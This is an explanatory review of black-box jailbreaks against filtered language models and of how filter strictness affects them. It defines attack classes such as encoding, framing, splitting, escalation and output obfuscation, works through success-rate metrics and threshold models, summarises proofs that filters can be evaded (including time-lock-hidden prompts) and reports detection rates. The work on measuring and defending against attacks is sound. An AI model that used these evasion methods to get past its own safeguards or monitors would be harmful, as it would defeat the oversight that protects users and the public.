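# Black-box jailbreaks against filtered language models, and the effect of filter strictness

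## Attackers, filters and how success is measured

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse harmful requests, and many also run a moderation filter, a separate component that blocks or reroutes content it scores as harmful. The filter is often a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. A company can make its filter stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks content or by widening the policy it enforces. Either change stops more harmful requests and usually more harmless ones too. The effect on a determined attacker who sees only the service's replies is less clear, and published success rates range from almost 0% to almost 100%.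 Much of that variation comes from differences in what the attacker is allowed to do and what counts as a success.

A trained refusal and a filter can fail separately. The refusal comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and reaches the user as text the model has written. A filter runs outside the model and doesn't change its weights. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the filters on Claude Fable 5 as smaller, automated AI systems that detect when someone asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces a harmful output. When a filter detects either, the service sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less ability in biology. This switch to a weaker model is called a fallback.

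Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, call trained refusals a model-level defence and filters a system-level one. They argue that earlier evaluations mostly looked at the model alone, and so may have overstated what attackers achieve in practice. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of such filters, also called guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) say that a jailbreak of a guarded system succeeds if and only if it gets past both the model's own training and the guardrail, so the quality of the underlying model still matters. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test of how well models withstand known jailbreaks, expect guarded systems to resist better than bare models, and better still when the underlying model is itself hard to jailbreak.

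### What the attacker can see, change and repeat

A white-box attacker has the model's weights. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the attacker can then alter any component or parameter of the model, retrain it on new examples and run it on their own machines. They can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to the prompt would shift the model's answer, and repeat an attempt as often as their hardware allows, with nobody watching.

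A provider's filter does not stop an attacker who has downloaded the model's weights, because the filter is a separate program on the provider's servers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanies a family of models that anyone can download, states that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. Developers who want the system-level protections of OpenAI's own products may have to build them. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* states that guards placed before and after the model can mitigate white-box attacks too. That can be true only where someone other than the attacker runs the model and keeps the guards switched on. For example, a hospital might host an open model for its staff behind a filter, and an attacker might download the same weights to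 test attacks on. The filter would still apply when the attacker tried those attacks on the hospital's copy.

Grey-box access lies between white-box and black-box access, but definitions differ. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, applies the term to attackers who receive limited signals such as log probabilities, which reflect how probable each word was under the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, applies it to any partial knowledge of a model, such as its architecture but not its parameters, and classes an attacker who sees confidence scores as black-box. The narrower *SoK* definition is more useful for moderation filters because it distinguishes attackers who can tell from a filter's score how close a request came to the threshold from those who see only a refusal.

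An attacker with black-box access can only send requests and read what the service returns. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), a proposed jailbreak defence, the attacker sees the final outcome of the whole system (the model's answer, if the request passed), but not the weights or the inner workings of the classifier. Studies differ widely in what they let such an attacker do. Maple and colleagues allow one prompt and one reply, with no chance to revise the prompt and try again. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how well models resist jailbreaks, lets the attacker observe refusals, rework the prompt repeatedly and practise on other models. This is much closer to the position of a real attacker, who has time to keep trying.

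To attack a closed service, an attacker can train or obtain a substitute model, such as one with open weights, develop the attack on it with white-box access, and then send the result to the target. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this a transfer attack. Researchers do not fully understand why it works. NIST reports that, in several studies, different models had learned partly overlapping decision boundaries, and that the target's inherent vulnerability and the substitute's complexity both influence success. Against a filtered service, the attack has to work on the filter as well as the model, and the attacker may not have a copy of the filter to practise on, though they can sometimes build one. NIST mentions researchers who got past Proofpoint's email protection system by training a shadow model and using what they learned from it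 against the real product.

Black-box attackers also differ in how much they learn from each reply. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, in which the attacker sees a confidence score, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the final label. Even the label alone can be enough, as recent techniques typically evade a classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries. However, that figure comes from research on machine-learning classifiers in general, much of it on images. Text is harder to change in small steps because words are discrete and the altered request must keep its meaning.

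A commercial language model may return more than a yes-or-no label but less than a score. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, when a classifier declines a request, the program receives a signal that marks the reply as a refusal, a sentence of explanation and usually the policy area concerned, such as cyber or biology. If the developer has switched fallback on, the reply also names the model that answered. A classifier can also block a streamed answer partway through, when the caller already has the first part. Anthropic tells developers to discard that part, but an attacker has no reason to do so. The reply doesn't include a score, but it reveals that a classifier made the decision and usually on what subject.

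Repeated attempts also have drawbacks for the attacker. Every declined request counts against the caller's rate limit. In three categories where it measures few false alarms, including biology, Anthropic also charges for refusals that arrive before any output, "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". For developers who use fallback, the service keeps a record for about an hour that a conversation has triggered a switch, and normally sends later turns straight to the weaker model. Anthropic's support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that users of the chat apps can switch back by hand, although the same content may trigger the classifier again. It also says that Anthropic is working "account trust signals" into its safeguards. A provider can also close an account, a power that OpenAI gives up when it releases weights. "Black-box"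 therefore covers both an attacker with a thousand free, anonymous tries and one with a single paid account that they cannot risk losing.

### The path of one request

Xin and colleagues write a guarded system as a formula, in which P is the prompt and LLM the language model:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

The order of events runs from the inside out. Suppose someone asks, in plain words, for something that the provider's policy forbids. The inner filter reads the request first. If it finds nothing wrong, it passes P on unchanged; if it flags the request, it returns a stock reply and the model never sees it. Say that the request gets through. The model now writes an answer, which may well be a refusal of its own. The outer filter reads that answer and either releases it or puts a stock reply in its place. The attacker succeeds only if three conditions hold together:

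- Filter(P) raises no flag.
- Filter(LLM(P)) raises no flag.
- A judge, which may be a person or another model, finds that the released text fulfils the attacker's harmful goal G.

Real services depart from the formula in two ways. First, with a fallback, a flagged request goes to a second model with its own safeguards, so the attacker may still get an answer, but from a less capable model. Second, P includes more than the last message. According to Anthropic's support page, its classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback.

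An input filter checks only the request. It can stop a harmful request before the provider uses any computing power on an answer, an advantage that Wang and colleagues stress, but it has to predict from the wording how the model will respond. Some early input filters measured only perplexity, roughly how improbable a string of text is. They catch attacks that leave gibberish in the prompt but miss those that read like normal prose. Most later input filters try to assess what the request means.

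An output filter reads the answer and nothing else. However cleverly a request hides its purpose, the disguise is of no help against an output filter if the model then answers in plain language. The weakness appears when the answer is in disguise too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two classes of attack that got past an earlier Anthropic system with one filter at each end. In a reconstruction attack, the request lies in fragments among harmless material, and the input filter misses it. In an output obfuscation attack, the model words its answer in a way that sometimes makes no sense to a reader who has not seen the request. (Many such disguises, standard encodings for instance, are readable without it.)

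Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. It first assesses the request alone, then checks the answer alongside the request as the model writes it, a batch of tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Fragments that looked harmless apart often become recognisable once the model begins to put them together, and a code word is easier to spot next to the request that introduced it. The team needed no special training for this and gave its input classifier the whole exchange to read. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing than the earlier pair of filters, because a larger model now had to check every answer. Cunningham and colleagues also built probes that read the model's internal activations, the intermediate results of its calculations, instead of the text. Only someone who runs the model can install such a filter.

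### Direct and disguised requests

Maple and colleagues put each harmful goal to a system in two forms. The seed prompt is a direct request that states the goal openly. The attack prompt is the same request disguised by a jailbreak technique, which hides its purpose through wording, encoding, framing or division into parts (papers often say "obfuscated"). The resilience gap is the share of safe answers to seed prompts minus the share of safe answers to attack prompts. Since the goal stays the same, the gap measures the effect of the disguise. Chouldechova and colleagues use "direct" differently. They call an attack direct if the attacker developed it on the target system itself, as opposed to a transfer attack, even if the request in it is heavily disguised.

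Most disguises belong to one of four classes. Encoding puts the request into a cipher, an unusual notation or a language in which the model's safety training is weak. NIST remarks that the plain and encoded prompts in one such attack mean exactly the same thing and should have been treated the same way. Framing wraps the request in a story, a role or a professional task. It is especially troublesome for strict filters, because novelists, nurses and security engineers send honest requests in much the same words. Splitting breaks a request into parts that each look innocent. Gradual escalation begins a conversation with harmless questions and moves towards the real goal in small steps, often by referring back to what the model has already said.

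How far back a filter reads matters most for escalation. Wang and colleagues distinguish filters that examine single words, whole prompts or answers, and entire sessions. A filter that checks messages separately may find nothing wrong with any of them, while one that checks the session can examine the whole progression.

Surveys also group attacks by how the attacker arrived at the wording, such as with an optimisation algorithm or a second language model. These categories overlap with framing and encoding, since a second model may produce either, so success rates "by attack type" from two papers may not cover the same types. Maple and colleagues avoid double counting by classifying each attack only under its dominant mechanism, out of seventeen. Any of these mechanisms can serve any harmful goal.

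### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which a judge finds a harmful answer. Xin and colleagues first compute it for the model without a filter. They then compute the filter's detection rate, the share of harmful test cases it flags, separately for requests and answers. The pass rate is the share of harmful cases flagged at neither point. These figures don't measure the filter's effect on ordinary users, which requires the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks. A filter that blocked everything would have a perfect pass rate of zero but a false positive rate of 100%. Measuring false positives requires a separate test set, which Xin and colleagues built by pairing each of 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic.

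A low pass rate is good for the provider, but attacks with a high pass rate can still fail, because the model may refuse or give a useless answer even when a request passes both filters. In one test by Xin and colleagues, 27% of attacks that used nested fictional scenarios passed OpenAI's moderation filter on both input and output, but their success rate against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was zero.

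Ten invented requests, all harmful, show how much the measures can differ. The output filter's verdict is on the answer the model would give without filters, even where the input filter would have blocked the request first.

| No. | Form | Input filter | Bare model | Output filter | Harmful answer from the filtered system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct | Flags | Refuses | No flag | No |
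| 2 | Direct | Flags | Refuses | No flag | No |
| 3 | Direct | Flags | Harmful answer | Flags | No |
| 4 | Direct | No flag | Refuses | No flag | No |
| 5 | Encoding | Flags | Harmful answer | No flag | No |
| 6 | Encoding | No flag | Harmful answer | Flags | No |
| 7 | Framing | No flag | Harmful answer | Flags | No |
| 8 | Framing | No flag | Harmful answer | No flag | Yes |
| 9 | Splitting | No flag | Refuses | No flag | No |
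| 10 | Escalation | No flag | Harmful answer | Flags | No |

The attacker succeeds with six of the ten requests against the bare model but only with request 8 against the filtered system, so the success rate drops from 60% to 10%. Each filter has a detection rate of only 40%, but the filters mostly catch different requests, so together they block seven of the ten. The pass rate is therefore 30%. Requests 4, 8 and 9 pass, but the model refused 4 and 9 anyway.

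Multiplying the pass rate by the bare model's success rate also gives the wrong final figure. With a pass rate of 30% and a bare success rate of 60%, the result would be 18%, almost double the true value. A refusal contains little for an output filter to flag, so refused requests are over-represented among those that pass. Multiplying would work only if passing the filters were unrelated to what the model answers. Researchers therefore have to test the filtered system itself to find out how often it gives harmful answers.

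The overall rates also obscure the difference between direct and disguised requests. One of the four direct requests succeeds against the bare model, and none succeeds against the filtered system. Five of the six disguised requests succeed without the filters, and one, number 8, succeeds with them. A test set with a larger share of direct requests would make both safeguards look better, even if neither had changed. A stricter threshold might catch number 8, depending on how harmful the filters scored it, as the next section discusses.

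All of this assumes one try per request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" is a misleading name, since most papers report the share of goals the attacker reached, not the share of attacks that worked. Some papers allow one try per goal and others hundreds. The team re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 0.89 and another 0.31 against the same model. The first method drew 392 answers for each goal and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the second drew only one. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 1% and K = 392, this is 98%.

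An attacker can get much of the benefit of a sophisticated disguise by repeating a plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, and sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. An earlier study that sampled one answer per request had reported 31% for the same model and requests. The two teams used different judges, which can make mistakes, but the gap is far too wide for the choice of judge to explain. Many of the 160 requests were also not very harmful. These tests used a model without a filter, where an attacker loses almost nothing by trying again. Repetition also helps against a filter. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through on each independent try, ten tries give a 65% chance of at least one success. But the provider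 can see every try, and on average nine in ten fail.

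## What theory says about stricter filters

A stricter filter might stop request 8 in the invented example. A lower threshold would catch requests that already score as slightly suspicious, whatever their topic. A wider policy might treat questions about growing viruses as violations even when nobody mentions a weapon. The provider could also retrain the filter on examples like request 8, which would change the scores. Retraining differs from simply making the filter stricter because it can help the filter catch more attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests.

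Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these effects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence with a signal and the average without one, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. For a filter, both can be calculated from H, the share of harmful requests it blocks, and FA, its false positive rate.

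d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Lowering the threshold reduces c and leaves d′ unchanged, while retraining can raise d′.

### A worked model of the threshold

Suppose a filter's scores for each type of request follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for harmless requests, 1.5 for disguised requests and 4 for direct requests. These values are invented, but they reflect the usual situation, in which direct requests for forbidden content stand out and disguised ones partly blend in with harmless requests.

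| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Disguised requests blocked | Direct requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 30.9% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 69.1% | 99.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 blocks another 13.6% of direct requests and 2.1% of harmless ones. Lowering it from 2 to 1 blocks only another 2.1% of direct requests, because only the left tail of their curve remains, but another 13.6% of harmless ones. The two curves are equally high at 2, halfway between their averages, so any step below that blocks a larger additional share of harmless requests than of direct ones.

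Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 still helps against disguised requests, blocking another 38% of them. But if attackers respond with wording that lowers their average score from 1.5 to 0.5, a threshold of 1 blocks 30.9% of their requests, the same share that a threshold of 2 blocked before. The filter still blocks 15.9% of harmless requests, compared with 2.3% at the old threshold.

To block 99% of disguised requests by changing only the threshold, the provider would have to lower it to about −0.8, which would also block 80% of harmless requests. Retraining the filter to raise the average disguised score from 1.5 to 3 would help far more. With the threshold at 2, the retrained filter would block 84.1% of disguised requests and still only 2.3% of harmless ones.

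A wider policy raises the scores of one group of requests without changing the rest. Suppose that 2% of harmless requests come from biology students and that attackers pose as such students. The provider extends its policy to the whole topic, so that requests from both groups now score 3 on average. At a threshold of 2, the filter blocks 84.1% of each group's requests. The overall false positive rate rises only from 2.3% to 3.9%, whereas lowering the threshold instead to block as many disguised requests would block 30.9% of harmless ones. The wider policy blocks far fewer harmless requests overall, but the additional ones it blocks all come from the students, and attackers can pose as somebody else. A false positive rate measured against the wider policy can also miss the students' blocked questions, because blocking them counts as correct once the policy forbids the topic.

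Real scores need not follow bell curves of equal width, but there is some evidence that strictness can change with little change in separation, as the bell-curve model implies. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured c and d′ for the refusals of 13 language models. They kept the users' requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation. As the instructions became more explicit, the models refused more readily. On average, c fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41. These averages correspond to refusing about 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of safe ones instead of 4.6%. d′ differed far more between models than between instructions. However, the study tested trained refusals rather than filters, and its three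 proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each under each instruction. Gupta and Tanwisuth also assumed bell curves to calculate d′, so their results can't confirm that real scores follow them.

### When harmful requests are rare

Percentages conceal how many people a strict filter affects. Suppose that a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, half direct and half disguised. The same filter then gives these totals:

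| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 1,350 | 1 in 31 |
| 2 | 64 | 22,750 | 1 in 355 |
| 1 | 85 | 158,640 | 1 in 1,880 |

Going from 3 to 2 makes the filter block about 1,100 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. Going from 2 to 1 makes it block about 6,700 more for each. That last step blocks about 20 more harmful requests, only one of which is direct.

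*StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors that watch AI agents for rogue behaviour, makes the same calculation with measured rates. One monitor caught 86% of rogue cases but also flagged 78% of innocent ones. Since only 8.1% of the cases were rogue, 91% of its alerts were false. The best monitor caught 95.4% of rogue cases and flagged 5.6% of innocent ones, so 60% of its alerts were correct. If only one case in 10,000 were rogue, as in the example above, about one in 590 of its alerts would be correct.

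Whether such odds are acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. Closing an account on a 1-in-355 chance would be indefensible. Sending the request to a somewhat weaker model does much less damage, so a provider may accept those odds as a safety margin.

### Policies that no program can enforce exactly

In the threshold model, the filter gives harmful requests higher scores on average than harmless ones. Several proofs describe situations in which any filter must make mistakes, or in which harmful text scores no higher than harmless text.

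The oldest of these limits comes from computability theory. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a policy that forbids text because of what it does, such as a program that acts as malware. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Therefore, no filter can correctly classify every program as malware or harmless.

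Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, turn this into a precise condition. They call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. If a model can produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm eventually gives the right verdict on every output. For example, a policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, but one that bans programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not.

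For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs. If a guard misjudged only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would turn it into an algorithm that decides the policy, and no such algorithm exists. A guard strict enough to pass nothing forbidden must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs.

A guard that blocks infinitely many permitted outputs may still block only a tiny share of what people request. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some sound guard blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. It passes the permitted strings in a finite set that covers nearly all use and blocks everything else. However, no single algorithm can produce such guards for every finite set. Real systems also limit the length of their answers, so the number of possible outputs is finite. An exact guard therefore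 exists in principle, but it may be impossible to find or require far too much computation to run.

A low average error does not protect a service from an attacker who looks for the guard's mistakes. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound of α × σ × λ for the expected loss per use, where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the least harm such an output does. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker and attackers succeed half the time, the expected loss over a million uses is at least 50λ, however rarely the guard makes a mistake with ordinary users.

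Some rules are easier to enforce while a program runs than before it starts. A monitor that sees every action and can stop each one can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions, even though no guard could predict from the program's text whether it would perform them. This helps with agents that send emails or run code, but not when the harm lies in information that a person reads.

### Answers in a private code

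A second result in *LLM Censorship* applies even when answers have a maximum length. Glukhov and colleagues prove that a filter must permit either every output or none if the user and the model can agree on a reversible code, the filter has no access to that code, and the policy forbids any encoded version of a forbidden text that the recipient can decode.

For any permitted text, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly the same string. A filter that reads only the string cannot distinguish an innocent answer from a forbidden one in code. Because the policy forbids the coded version, the filter has to block every permitted text. Amer and colleagues reach a different conclusion for bounded outputs because their policy is a fixed list of strings, whereas the policy here depends on what the reader can decode.

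The proof gives no useful upper bound on the attacker's effort. In the most extreme case that Glukhov and colleagues consider, a service permits only two answers, and an attacker extracts a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits a character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests, and the model would have to carry out each conversion without error. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem, which concerns filters that check only the answer, doesn't strictly apply to a filter that combines information from inputs and outputs. The exchange classifier built by Cunningham and colleagues is such a filter, so its input would include any explanation of the code in the request.

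### Filters with less computing power than the model

An attacker could avoid this problem by hiding the request as well. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible in some circumstances if the filter is much faster than the model. The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic tools that let a sender quickly seal a message so that nobody can open it without performing a set number of calculation steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't speed up the process.

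The theorem begins with any source of innocent prompts, provided that the prompts are varied enough. If time-lock puzzles exist, there is a language model, and a way of generating adversarial prompts for it, such that:

- the adversarial prompts can draw harmful answers from the model;
- no input filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish them from the innocent prompts.

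The proof hides a harmful request in randomness. A program that writes innocent prompts makes many random choices between possible words. The proof uses a sealed harmful request to determine those choices instead. The sealed request looks random to a filter without the time to open it, so the finished prompt looks like any other innocent prompt. The model has enough time to recover the sealed request from the word choices, open it and answer it.

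Against such an attack, the threshold doesn't affect how well the filter separates the two groups. In the worked model, the adversarial and harmless prompts would both average 0, so d′ would be zero and a threshold of 1 would block 15.9% of each. The theorem holds for any sufficiently varied class of prompts, so a wider policy solves the problem only if it leaves no such class open. A service could do this by accepting only requests from a short approved list, but it would then be of little use as a general assistant.

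The 2025 paper also covers much more powerful filters, but only when the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or if the attacker uses a public key whose private counterpart the model holds, no filter that runs in polynomial time (the usual definition of efficient computation) can detect the hidden prompts. These results need weaker assumptions than time-lock puzzles. The shared-key version requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and the public-key version requires public-key encryption.

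The revised paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), keeps the time-lock theorem and stresses that it needs no such cooperation, because anyone who spends enough time can open the time-lock.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for output filters, even those that run for longer than the model. For every ordinary model, there can be a harmful one of similar speed whose answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the ordinary model's. The harm appears only after more computation than the filter can perform. As an example of harm that is hard to recognise, they give a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They concede that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Harm is much easier to recognise in plain instructions for making a weapon than in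 the business plan, so the theorem gives little reason to expect an output filter to miss such instructions.

A filter could also rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails too if the hidden message can survive the rewriting. Their proof relies on watermarks, hidden marks that identify a text's origin, so it covers only the kinds of edit that some watermark can withstand, and no known watermark withstands every edit.

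### Harmful knowledge from harmless answers

The attacks described so far all conceal something forbidden, which a filter with enough information could in principle find. An attacker can also ask only for things that the policy permits and combine the answers elsewhere. Glukhov and colleagues described this in 2023 using the example of malicious software, whose separate functions are often ordinary pieces of code. The method is limited because the attacker has to know how the parts fit together. In the extreme case, an attacker could request a forbidden text one letter at a time, but would already have to know the text to assemble it.

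Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, developed a theory of such attackers. What they call a security adversary, such as an ordinary jailbreaker, tries to make the model produce a forbidden output. An inferential adversary tries to become more confident of a forbidden conclusion, and may succeed without a single forbidden output. For a question with one correct answer, their measure of what leaks is

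leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

where p₀ is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer beforehand and p₁ the confidence afterwards. If confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 1.98 (with natural logarithms). If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

If a defence limits the expected leakage from any single answer to ε, the total after k answers is at most kε plus a term for how the answers build on one another. That term is zero if the answers are independent given the attacker's prior beliefs. Even then, keeping the total within a fixed limit means setting ε to that limit divided by k.

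Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple defence that limits leakage by returning the real answer with some probability and a blank otherwise. If the most revealing answer could leak 0.5, and the provider wants no more than 0.5 to leak over 100 questions, each answer may leak 0.005 on average. The defence can then return the real answer only 1% of the time, and an honest user who asks about the same subject loses 99% of the benefit. They also prove that, under any defence that limits leakage in this way, an honest user can learn a lot only if what they want to know differs from what the attacker wants to know, or if the answers make the attacker more confident of permitted conclusions.

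The experiment that accompanies the theory is less convincing. It used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a small open filter had flagged as unsafe, and applied the same filter to a model's inputs and outputs. Asking harmless-looking sub-questions leaked more information than a conventional jailbreak and triggered the filter less often, although for one of the two attacking models the difference in chemistry was not statistically significant. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) objects that strong models answer these questions when asked directly, and that splitting the questions up makes the answers less accurate.

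More recent work uses harder tasks. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026), a fairly small model closed 57–78% of the measured capability gap on one cybersecurity benchmark and 33–67% on another by combining permitted answers from safety-trained models. The paper acknowledges that blocking every formula or small routine that might contribute to misuse would substantially hinder legitimate technical work.

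Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because the parts are harmless and should receive the same scores as anyone else's questions. A wider policy can cover the parts, but it also restricts everyone who needs them for ordinary work. A defence could also track what each user has obtained over time, as the one in *Magnet* (2026) does.

### How far the proofs reach

The time-lock theorem proves that there is at least one model for which fast input filters fail. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result more broadly, as true of any filter-based system, now or in future. The model in the proof has a special mode for opening sealed requests, which Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. They reply that a filter imposed from outside has to work for every model, whatever its internals. This argument is strong against a regulator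 who hopes to certify unknown models by filtering them, but weaker against a company that filters one model of its own and knows how it trained it.

They also point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. Something similar has already happened with filters. In a follow-up study, a team led by Jaiden Fairoze got commercial models to answer requests in a disguise that the models could decode but the filters could not. The disguise was far simpler than a time-lock puzzle, and Fairoze told Quanta Magazine that "we didn't really use any actual cryptography."

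Ball and colleagues ran a small test with two open filters. One let through 34% of unencoded jailbreak prompts and 66–88% of encoded ones, depending on the code. The other let through 79% of unencoded prompts and 78–92% of encoded ones. Both filters were weak even without encoding, and their developers could train them to recognise common codes. That training wouldn't help against a true time-lock, which no filter can open without taking the required time. The experiments therefore support the general idea that attackers can exploit a gap in computing power, but they don't test the theorem.

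The proof by Ball and colleagues compares the time that the filter and the model have for one prompt, not their budgets. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusions that filtering takes computing resources comparable to the model's own and that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. The proof also requires a large gap between the two times, usually t for the model against t^ε for the filter, where t is the number of steps needed to open the puzzle and ε lies between 0 and 1. If t is a million and ε is one half, the theorem covers filters that can take about a thousand steps. It may not cover a filter that uses a tenth as much computation as the model.

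The cryptographic assumptions are probably the safest part of the argument, although nobody has proved them. The best-known time-lock puzzle relies, like RSA encryption, on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A filter that could factor them quickly could open the puzzle by a shortcut. In *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, Recht (2026) describes rumours in November 2026 that somebody had broken RSA as irresponsible, but he finds it puzzling that factoring should be so hard. The theorem doesn't depend on factoring alone. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) lists constructions from other mathematical problems, and Ball and colleagues cite puzzles based on lattices, which may withstand even quantum computers.

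### Filters that read the model's internal state

The time-lock theorem covers filters that work from outside the model, whereas probes like those of Cunningham and colleagues read its internal activations. To answer a sealed request, the model must first open it, and the request may then be present in the activations in a form that a probe can recognise without repeating the work. The probe could act only after the model had started computing, so it would save less computation than an input filter, but it could still stop the answer. This is consistent with Ball and colleagues' argument that a system's judgment cannot be separated from its intelligence.

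Access to a model's internals makes detection possible but doesn't guarantee it. Glukhov and colleagues left methods that use internals out of their proofs and expected reliable detection to be hard to guarantee. Amer and colleagues regard probes as evidence about particular systems rather than a general guarantee. A model's structure can also make it hard to inspect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that, for some tasks, a defender who sees only a corrupted model's inputs and outputs can repair it no more efficiently than by learning the task from scratch. It adds that Christiano and colleagues found a similar result for defenders with full access to the model, under strong cryptographic assumptions. These results matter most when the defender doesn't trust whoever built the model. A company that trained its own model has less reason to expect a deliberately hidden mechanism,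 and can measure how well its probes separate harmful from harmless requests.

Probes help little when an attacker assembles harmful knowledge from harmless answers. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* points out that the provider may never receive the information that makes the fragments harmful. If the model receives only an ordinary technical question, its activations contain no harmful purpose for a probe to find.

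## Laboratory tests of direct and disguised requests

The worked threshold model is based on the assumption that disguising a request lowers its score. Researchers can measure how much by sending a filter the same harmful goals in plain and disguised form without changing its settings. Xin and colleagues did this with the 417 pairs of harmful and harmless requests mentioned earlier. To build the set, they merged five existing collections and removed requests for nearly the same thing. The set covers ten categories of harm.

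The researchers disguised the harmful requests with ten published attacks and sent them to five small open models and two from OpenAI, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. Some attacks ran only on the open models, and one ran only on OpenAI's. The researchers screened the prompts with six filters and the answers with five of those six. The two most practical filters for screening every request were OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, a language model that Meta retrained to classify harmful text. The researchers used GPT-4 to classify whether each answer fulfilled the harmful goal.

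### The same goals, plain and disguised

The table shows how often each filter flagged prompts to GPT-4-Turbo (input) and its answers (output), along with the pass rate. For direct requests, Xin and colleagues report a single detection rate per filter, which the table lists under input.

| Form of request | Success without filter | OpenAI: input | OpenAI: output | OpenAI: pass | Llama Guard: input | Llama Guard: output | Llama Guard: pass |
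|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 77% | – | – | 96% | – | – |
| Plain question inside a template | 97% | 100% | 85% | 0% | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Escalation | 32% | 76% | 17% | 22% | 96% | 14% | 4% |
| Nested fiction | 6% | 73% | 8% | 27% | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Rephrasing by a second model | 66% | 61% | 16% | 38% | 69% | 40% | 21% |
| Splitting | 12% | 57% | 13% | 43% | 62% | 49% | 19% |
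| Code-based encoding | 54% | 1% | 53% | 47% | 39% | 77% | 21% |

The template attack was the most successful of the six against the model without a filter, but none of its prompts passed either filter. OpenAI's service flagged 100% of them, compared with 77% of the direct requests. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *JailbreakRadar*, a comparison of 17 attacks, that this attack leaves the forbidden question in the prompt. A filter can therefore react to the question, the strange text around it, or both.

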